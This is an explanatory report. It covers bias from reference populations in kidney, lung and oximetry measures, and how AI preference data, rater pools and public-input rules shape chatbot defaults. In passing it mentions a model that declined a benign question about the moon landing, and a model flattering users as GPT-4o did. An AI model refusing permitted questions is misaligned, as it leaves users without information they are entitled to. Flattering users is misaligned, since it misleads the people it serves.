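*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with chronic kidney disease and calculated their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) with and without a coefficient for race. The coefficient raised their eGFR by an average of 4.8 mL/min/1.73 m². Without it, patients were 35% more likely to have an eGFR that fell below 20, and the median time to reach that level was 1.9 years shorter.

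That is good evidence of delayed eligibility, but the researchers did not measure how long patients waited for a kidney. They also removed the race term from the old equation, whereas the later correction refitted the whole equation. It is not settled whether the old equation was more accurate with or without the race term. The term made estimates too high near the transplant threshold, but an earlier analysis of the same cohort found that leaving it out produced larger errors across the full range of kidney function.

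### What replaced the race term

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it spent ten months considering six criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for patients and the diversity of the people whose data were used to develop each kidney function equation. It recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation that does not include race, which came out in September 2021.

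The 2021 equation came from a new fit to everyone's data, with no variable for whether a patient was Black, rather than from deleting the old equation's multiplier. Where two groups have different average relationships between creatinine and kidney function, a single equation tends to fall between them. Black patients' estimates therefore go down by less than the old multiplier had added, while other patients' estimates go up somewhat.

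The new estimates can also harm patients. Doctors use kidney function to choose drug doses, so a Black patient whose kidney function is better than the new estimate could get too little of a medicine or be refused it. A patient of another race whose estimate rises may wait longer for a transplant.

One measure of accuracy in the validation study was how many estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. For a patient with a measured GFR of 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 would pass. That margin of 6 is larger than the average effect of the race term, so an equation could do well on this test and still put many patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

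In June 2022 the American organ transplant network required hospitals to use race-neutral estimates for new registrations, but *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the rule left out Black patients already on the list, who had lost waiting time under the old equations. In January 2023 the network began requiring hospitals to credit these patients with the time they had lost.

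### One lung equation instead of four

Lung function tests measure how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate equations for White, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian people, plus a fifth for everyone else.

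The equation for Black people predicted smaller lungs, so a low result could look normal. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.2 litres, and the standard deviation is 0.5 litres. If the predicted value is 3.7 litres, the z-score is −1.0, which is normal. If the predicted value is 4.1 litres, the z-score is −1.8, which is below the usual cutoff of −1.64.

Average lung function differs between populations, partly because of genetic ancestry and partly because of environmental exposures, but race is a poor substitute for ancestry. If bad air or poverty had reduced lung function in the reference population, the equation treated the reduced function as normal, much as a growth chart would if it included undernourished children.

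The strongest argument against the separate equations was that they did not predict illness any better. People with lower lung function are more likely to die, whatever their race. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions of clinical events or complications after surgery. The adjustment may also have hidden emphysema in Black patients.

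In 2022 GLI published a single equation, GLI Global, which the American Thoracic Society recommended in April 2023. The equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, so GLI changed how it combined its reference groups but did not find a new reference population. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that "race neutral" means that nobody uses the patient's race to choose an equation.

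### Who gained and who lost a diagnosis

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both sets of equations to the same American patients. Under the new set, the number of Black patients with signs of restriction, meaning lungs that held less air than expected, rose by nearly 40%. More than 10% of all the Black patients newly showed these signs, and more than 20% moved to a higher level of severity. The comparison does not show how many of the newly labelled patients were ill.

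A new diagnosis can bring treatment or disability payments. It can also disqualify someone from a job that requires healthy lungs, such as firefighting, or lead a surgeon to decide that an operation is too risky. An average that includes groups with smaller expected lungs usually gives White patients a lower expected value than the old White equation did, so some may lose a diagnosis and the benefits that depend on it.

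The new equation can also be a poor fit for populations outside the United States. In Tanzania, researchers built local equations and compared them with other equations on the same adults.

| Equations | Tanzanian adults with restriction |
|---|---|
| Earlier Tanzanian equations | 6 |
| New local equations | 13 |
| GLI 2022, race-neutral | 28 |
| GLI 2012, race-specific | 48 |

In these figures from *Spirometric reference equations and lung function testing in adults from Southwestern Tanzania*, the 2022 equation gives about twice as many cases as the new local ones. Some of the extra cases may be healthy people, and others may have lung damage common enough locally to have lowered the local reference. The 2012 result is puzzling because GLI's equation for Black people would normally give fewer cases than the average, not more. The researchers may have used one of the other 2012 equations.

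*Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* states that a laboratory's reference should ideally represent the community it serves, but also endorses the race-neutral global equation. These recommendations can conflict because comparing patients with their neighbours can hide poor lung function across the whole community, which a global reference can reveal.

### How oximeters miss low oxygen

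A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from blood that doesn't, so the device can estimate the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Manufacturers calibrate this estimate by testing the device on a reference population of volunteers whose arterial blood they also analyse.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* links the resulting errors in oxygen readings to the cheap light sources in commercial devices, which emit a band of colours instead of a single one.

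The previous international standard for pulse oximeters required only ten participants in manufacturers' tests and set no requirement for skin tone, according to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended more diverse testing in 2013 but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched the public summaries of devices the FDA had cleared since 2016 and found that only 25% contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have tested diverse groups without mentioning it, but buyers could not have learned this from the summaries.

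The best-known evidence of harm comes from an American hospital study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that when an oximeter showed 92–96%, the patient's true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. The difference is smaller in pooled results from several studies, where Black patients were 1.84 times as likely as white patients to have low oxygen that the device missed.

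Most of those studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin and colleagues instead used an instrument to measure the skin tone of 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied to people with covid-19 at home, comparing 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

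Such small differences matter because patients act on thresholds. The health service told people at home to seek medical help at 94% and to go to an emergency department at 92%. Martin and colleagues counted how often a device showed more than 94% when the true level was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2–26.9% of readings for lighter skin and 7.6–62.2% for darker skin. For each device, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for darker skin as for lighter skin.

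A calculation shows how a small bias can have such a large effect. Suppose the true level is 92% and a device's readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Without bias, about 9% of readings will be above 94%. If the device reads 1.5 points too high on average, about 37% will be above 94%.

The patients in the study were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home. The devices also gave more false alarms for people with lighter skin. False alarms can lead to unnecessary hospital visits, but they are usually less dangerous than missed low oxygen.

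The bias can also affect other tests that depend on oximeters. Sleep clinics often count an interruption in breathing only if the patient's oxygen level drops. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which this method detected roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow among Black participants than among white participants.

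### Testing oximeters by skin tone

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA warned the public in February 2021, consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance in January 2025.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy adults while lowering their oxygen levels under controlled conditions. Testers would use the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale to divide participants into three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), with at least a quarter of participants in each. Because people can disagree about shades, testers would also measure skin colour with an instrument, and at least half of the darkest group would have to measure below a set value.

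The draft keeps a limit on overall error, the root mean square of the differences between the device's readings and the blood samples:

$$A_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{reading}_i-\text{blood sample}_i)^2}$$

This must be below 3 points. The draft adds that the difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups must be below 1.5 points when the true oxygen level is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

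A device can meet the overall limit and still be inaccurate for a minority. Suppose a device has no bias for three-quarters of participants but reads 3 points too high on average for the rest, and that readings in both groups have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its overall error is 2.5 points, which passes. The 3-point difference between groups would fail the new limit at higher oxygen levels, but not at lower ones.

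Even the new limits may be too generous, because a limit on average error does not directly limit how often a device misses a dangerous reading. In the English study, average readings differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points between darker and lighter skin, roughly within the stricter limit, but the devices still missed low oxygen several times as often in patients with darker skin. These results are not directly comparable with those from FDA's test, which uses healthy people and requires the manufacturer to show with statistical confidence that the difference is below the limit.

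The guidance is not binding, and as of late 2026 it was still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, which means FDA will publish it if resources permit.

The draft also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, including many sold in pharmacies and online, as MedTech Dive points out. Medical oximeters already on the market could stay there without new tests. As an incentive to manufacturers, though, FDA promises to review new labels within 30 days if a device has performed comparably across skin tones and needs no other changes.

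The international standard changed sooner, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in April 2026. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) requires more participants and a more even range of skin pigmentation, lowers the permitted overall error, and makes manufacturers determine how much a device's error depends on pigmentation. ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires them, and FDA's draft still refers to the 2017 edition.

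### Three kinds of correction

The four cases involve three kinds of correction, which require different decisions.

| Correction | Case | What someone has to decide | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a new reference by a stated norm | Child growth | Which conditions count as good | 13 years from WHO's review to the new standards |
| Remove a group term | Kidney function | How to fit one equation to everyone | 14 months from the task force to the new equation |
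| Remove a group term | Lung function | How much weight each group gets | 10 years from the separate equations to the single one |
| Require results by group | Blood oxygen | Which groups to compare and how large a difference to allow | Five years from FDA's warning to the ISO standard, with FDA's guidance unfinished |

Choosing a reference by a stated norm works best when people agree on the goal. Few people dispute that babies should be well fed, so WHO could defend leaving out children who were not. A company could similarly select raters for medical or legal questions, where it can name the expertise it wants. Naming the right conditions for judging whether a chatbot should be gentle or blunt would be harder.

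Removing a group term can be quick, because researchers may be able to reuse existing data. But it replaces several averages with one, which may fit some groups worse. The same change would do little for preference data, since a standard reward model already learns without information about the raters.

Requiring results by group lets manufacturers choose the remedy, such as a better light source, a new formula or, as in crash testing, a design that adjusts to the user. It also reveals failures that an overall average hides. Oximeter makers can check each group's readings against arterial blood samples. An AI developer could report how often people in each group prefer a model's answers, but questions of taste have no such independent measurement, so a difference between groups would not show which group's preference the default should follow.

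## What happens when the pool, the aggregation or the model is changed?

Researchers and companies have tried five ways of changing the defaults that come from preference data. They have recruited a wider range of raters, given some raters' choices more weight, combined choices by a different rule, let users adjust the model, and asked the public to help write its rules. The results are hard to compare because the designers of these methods want different things from a model when people disagree.

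*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and distinguishes three aims. Suppose a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Aim | What the model would do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a range of views | Explain all three positions | Check that it includes every position residents hold and invents none |
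| Follow a stated view | Answer from a priority the user names, such as access for people with limited mobility | Check that the answer is faithful to that priority |
| Match a population's shares | Choose the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Compare its answers with a survey of residents |

A model can roughly match how often a group chooses each answer and still leave out a minority view. For example, if its members choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time is close to the group's shares but never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

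A chatbot can also cover every view more easily on a policy question than on a question of tone. It can describe three street plans in one reply, but unless it offers several drafts, its message about the impossible deadline has to be either gentle or blunt.

### Recruiting a wider range of people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), using Prolific, an online research marketplace. The samples from the United States and the United Kingdom roughly matched each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

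Each participant described their background and values, then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without any guidelines on what made an answer good. An identifier links every score to the participant's profile, and most preference datasets lack such a link.

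The researchers ranked the models by how often people scored one above another. The ranking changed with the people and with the subject:

- Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' scores counted.
- A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia.
- A small Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa.
- Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

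Some of this movement is probably due to chance. The regional groups were not large, and when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models changed places a good deal.

Their second test is more informative about rater pools. They let a small group choose the model it rated highest on average, then measured how well that choice suited other people. Groups of 100 drawn from the whole American sample usually chose better for the country than groups of 10, 20 or 50, or groups of 100 men. But groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, possibly because people with similar tastes find the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups, even though their choices seemed to leave non-white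 participants worse off.

Broader recruitment is not expensive by the standards of AI companies. PRISM's participants earned about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each. Staff, software and marketplace fees would add to that. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it used English.

The main objection is that even the people in a better pool would still have to share one default. When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, they picked it only 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time. Kirk and colleagues had people choose among finished models, so their test does not show how much a model would change if a developer trained it on ratings from PRISM's participants instead of its usual raters.

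### Giving some raters more weight

A developer who can't recruit more people from a group can count the choices of its existing raters more heavily, by multiplying the loss for each comparison by the rater's weight. This weight is the group's target share of the pool divided by its actual share. Suppose group 1 makes up 70% of a pool and group 2 makes up 30%, and the developer wants them to count equally. Each rater in group 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each rater in group 2 gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67.

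Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends more on fewer people. Survey researchers estimate the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$. For 100 raters split 70 to 30, the formula gives 100²/(70 × 0.71² + 30 × 1.67²), or about 84, so the weighted pool is about as precise as 84 raters with equal weights. Precision falls quickly as the smaller group shrinks. If group 2 had only five of the 100 raters, giving it half the influence would cut the effective number to 19, and each of those five people's quirks would strongly affect the default.

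In the earlier example, group 1 prefers the gentle answer (A) 80% of the time and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. Weighting the two groups equally gives A exactly 50% of the vote. The reward model then scores A and B equally, so further training doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If the starting model wrote the gentle answer nine times in ten, the trained model will too. Equal weighting removes group 1's advantage but doesn't set a default, so someone still has to choose one or accept the starting model's.

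Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing one perspective into two can increase its influence without changing anyone's opinion. If a developer split group 2 into older and younger raters and gave all three groups equal weight, A's share would fall from 50% to 40%. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer and β were 0.1, it would give the blunt answer about 98% of the time after training. Weighting by demographic group may do little in practice, since age, gender and nationality explain so little of raters' choices.

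Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how a reward model changes when the balance of its pool changes. They varied the number of raters in each of two groups instead of the groups' weights, but the effects should be similar. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions that gave the two groups different preferences.

| Ratio of group 1 to group 2 | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 |
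|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even with a 2 to 1 pool, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices no better than chance. Replacing a 10 to 1 pool with an even one raised accuracy by 28 points for the smaller group and lowered it by about five for the larger group.

Whether this is an improvement overall depends on the population the model serves. Chakraborty and colleagues report that total accuracy rose from 56.8% to 68.6%, but their total weights both groups equally. In a population also split 10 to 1, average accuracy would have been slightly higher with the unbalanced pool, at 68.9% compared with 67.1%. A developer who reweights to help a small group should expect to justify it as fairness to that group, because average accuracy may not improve.

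### Choosing a jury

Jury learning keeps a record of who disagreed and lets the developer decide later whose judgement should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed it for systems that classify items, such as a filter that decides whether a comment is toxic. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would judge a new item.
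2. The developer sets the makeup of a jury by allocating seats to raters with particular characteristics.
3. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit those seats and predicts each one's vote.
4. It averages the votes within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

A site that moderates insults aimed at a religious minority could give half the seats on a jury to members of that minority, even if they make up only 3% of the raters. Because the seats are separate from the training data, the site could use a different jury for another subject without collecting new labels. It could also compare the verdicts of different juries before acting.

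With a jury, the developer openly decides how many seats each group gets. The balance of the rater pool has the same kind of influence on a majority vote, but a developer may never notice it. If a jury for the deadline question had four seats for group 1 and eight for group 2, A would get 40% of the expected votes, and anyone who read the seat allocation could see why.

Jury learning needs a dataset that records which judgements came from the same person, and each person must have judged enough items for a model to learn how they judge. A more serious problem is that the model predicts the jurors' votes. When it has little data about a juror, it must rely on what similar raters chose, so it could base a Black juror's vote on a stereotype of Black people, and the jury would look diverse without reflecting its members' own views. Developers should check the predictions against fresh judgements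 from the jurors themselves, especially those who often disagree with their own group.

### Raising the worst-served group's score

MaxMin-RLHF changes how training combines the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best explains their choices. They then retrain each model on its assigned raters and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. This identifies which raters disagree with which, unlike a model that predicts only the spread of rewards. The developer must choose the number of groups but doesn't need to know anyone's age or nationality.

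The language model then trains on

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the model to raise that score. When another group falls to the bottom, training turns to that one.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The case was easy because one review can satisfy both preferences.

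The larger test used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. The table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging for each group, preferred the trained model to the original, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, with ten raters from group 1 for each one from group 2 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
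| Ordinary RLHF, with equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Group 2 gained about 12 points between the first row and the last. MaxMin-RLHF also learned its rewards from equal groups, so nearly two-thirds of that gain came from balancing the pool. The method itself added about four points, which could be due to chance in a test with 50 prompts, although it helped group 2 in all three pairs. GPT-4 served as both the raters and the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence of how real people would respond.

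*MPO* (2025) proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less compute than existing methods. It reports that those methods require developers to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning, and that the competing goals can make training unstable.

The rule's fairness is also open to dispute. In the deadline example, no single answer pleases both groups, so MaxMin-RLHF would give each answer half the time, whether group 2 made up 30% of the pool or 1%. Someone who wanted a gentle answer would get a blunt one half the time for the sake of a group that might be tiny. If the assignment step put careless or malicious raters in their own group, that group would get the same protection.

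Another difficulty is that Bradley–Terry scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. Adding 0.69 to all of group 2's scores would not change any prediction about its choices, but it would make group 2 appear better served, and the trained model would give A 75% of the time instead of 50%. The raters' choices don't determine a common starting point for the groups' scores, so developers must choose one before they can say which group is worst off.

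### Letting users change the model

The remedies described so far still produce one default for everyone. A steerable model can give different people different answers, based on what they ask for or on a profile of them. For example, a user who asks for blunt answers can get them, whatever the raters preferred.

Personalization leaves the default in place for everyone who sets nothing. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of its public survey on how its models should behave, presents personalization as a response to the fact that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but adds that "the defaults of a model are powerful". People who don't know that a setting exists, or can't easily describe what they want, still depend on the original raters.

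Steering is most reliable when users state the preference themselves. It is riskier when a developer supplies a label, such as a nationality or an age, and expects the model to know what such people want. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that compares the model with members of the group before and after steering:

$$\text{improvement} = d(\text{default},\, \text{group}) - d(\text{steered},\, \text{group})$$

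Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of answers. "Default" stands for the model's answers without instructions, "steered" for its answers when told to represent the group, and "group" for the answers of the group's members. A positive result means steering brought the model closer to the group.

Suppose 60% of older people prefer formal letters, and a model writes formally 50% of the time by default. When told that the user is 70, it writes formally 90% of the time. The change is in the right direction, but the error grows from 10 points to 30, so the improvement is −0.2. A developer who checked only whether the model responded to the user's age would count this stereotype as a success. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that makes up a difference between those groups is not representing anyone.

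Checking only the average across groups can miss a model's errors about each group. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. People in the first group choose A 80% of the time, and people in the second choose it 20% of the time. The model predicts the reverse, but its average is still correct at 50%.

| | People who choose A | Model's prediction | Error |
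|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | None |

A company that published only the bottom row could claim a perfect match with the population while misrepresenting both groups. Similarly, oximeter makers could hide errors on darker skin when regulators asked only for overall accuracy.

A recent experiment suggests that even detailed profiles are not enough for language models to reproduce a population's opinions. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In such a poll, ordinary citizens study and discuss a question before deciding. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave several language models the survey records of real respondents and had each model play 498 of them. Among the real participants who took a side at the start, 57% wanted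 to resume construction. Among the simulated ones, the figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After reading summaries of the issue and debating in groups of six, the simulated citizens leaned against construction in every model, with 31–49% in favour, while support among the real panel had risen to 59%.

The experiment tested whether models could predict opinions on energy policy, which is harder than adjusting the tone of a reply. But it used much richer information than an age or a nationality, and the errors differed so much between models that they must have come largely from the models. Similarly, in Elle's tests of reward models, naming a group usually made the match with that group worse.

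Personal models avoid group labels by learning from an individual's own choices. This requires a history of those choices, which raises privacy questions, and the model can learn preferences that are bad for the person. Kirk and colleagues note that people may want such things as chatbots that seem human, despite evidence of harm. A model that adapted to each user's approval could flatter them as GPT-4o did.

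### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers who use AI feedback can ask the public for rules instead of ratings. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 with a sample of 1,002 American adults balanced by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had given confusing answers in trials. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the project.

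Participants used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements, for example that the AI should be respectful, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, unclear or beyond what written principles could change, which left 275.

To select from these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and the score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement $s$:

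$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

There were two groups, and the cutoff was 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and just miss the cutoff. If one group had 70% of the participants and 95% of them supported a statement, but only 40% of the other group did, overall support would be 78.5% but the score would be 0.38 (0.95 × 0.4).

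*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because either of the two groups could block a principle that most participants wanted, though a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not. The score also favours statements that hardly anyone opposes, so it is least useful on divisive subjects, where the choice of reference population matters most.

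The finished constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
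| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Less bias in all nine | More bias in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

Human judges found the models about equally helpful, but the models differed in what they would discuss. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

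The model probably matched the public's political opinions less closely because the public had asked it to be impartial. Huang and colleagues think it refused to give an opinion more often, which made its answers less like the public's. By Wu and Bodhwani's distinctions, the model followed a stated rule better but was worse at matching the share of the population that held each opinion. Anyone who judged it only by how well it matched those shares would conclude that public input had failed.

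It is less clear how closely the model followed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had investigated whether a model trained this way follows a particular principle in its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure either, and they let the model resolve conflicts between principles. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human preference data, so the public's rules supplemented the old rater pool rather than replacing it.

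### What OpenAI changed after asking 1,000 people

OpenAI's 2025 project started from judgements of particular answers. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had written three of the four answers to express different opinions about the best reply, so participants saw a wider range than raters usually do.

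A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, so the 80% figure may overstate how well the rules themselves match participants' preferences. Some of the agreement could instead come from similarities between the preferences of the new participants and those of the earlier raters.

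OpenAI tried two methods of finding changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a model proposed and tested new wording by itself. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a person can't read the reasons of millions of users. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

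One adopted change clarified the rule on political content. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allows persuasive political writing for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular group. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, participants also supported political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of mass political targeting and postponed the erotica proposal for further research.

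The Model Spec limits tailored persuasion even when people request it for themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments for the other side, but it may not build a case around his circumstances, because otherwise anyone could get such a case by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

This is a reasonable safeguard, and participants who judged one answer at a time had little reason to think about mass manipulation. But it also shows that, in Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence about what a community wants and had no authority over the result, because OpenAI had not agreed in advance to follow their decisions. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept public proposals about its highest-ranking rules, which users and businesses can't override.

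### Keeping disagreement in the rules

OpenAI later published the participants' reasons in reusable form in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen because they have high ratings and don't conflict with each other.

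One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version omits both criteria and lists a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their pool.

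Researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the scores predicted the order of 75–76% of pairs correctly. A short list of shared criteria can therefore predict a group's average preferences fairly well but still be a poor guide to what an individual user wants.

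*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that written rules record such divisions. Citizens would draft, test and revise a constitution over time, and mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. In the paper's simulations, the process withstood half of the citizens acting in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the smaller body that deliberates for them acted in good faith. Those citizens were computer agents, so the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave. A constitution with contested provisions would need to specify what the model should do about them, because the model will still give some answer to users who ask about them.

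## What do laws and technical standards require of rater pools?

Developers are free to adopt any of these remedies or none. The European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2025, regulates how some companies label their training data and requires others to describe theirs publicly. As of December 2026, neither set of rules explicitly requires companies to say who the raters were.

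### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". That wording covers preference data. A company that trained a hiring assistant on recruiters' choices between two summaries of a candidate would need to manage how it collected and combined those choices, and examine them for bias.

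The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Where applicable, it must have appropriate statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the company intends the system to be used. For the hiring assistant, those people are the applicants. A dataset could cover applicants of every age and background and still record only the choices of a few recruiters in one city. A regulator might apply the requirement to raters too, since preference data describes them as well as the material they rated, but the text is unclear on this.

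"Free of errors" is an awkward goal for judgements of taste, because a company could try to reach it by removing raters who disagree with the majority. A more useful clause requires companies to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". To do that properly, a company would have to decide whether its raters extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or represent the public. Coyne thinks this decision should come before any check on raters.

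These rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendments to 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for systems in listed areas such as employment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

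### What chatbot developers must document

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

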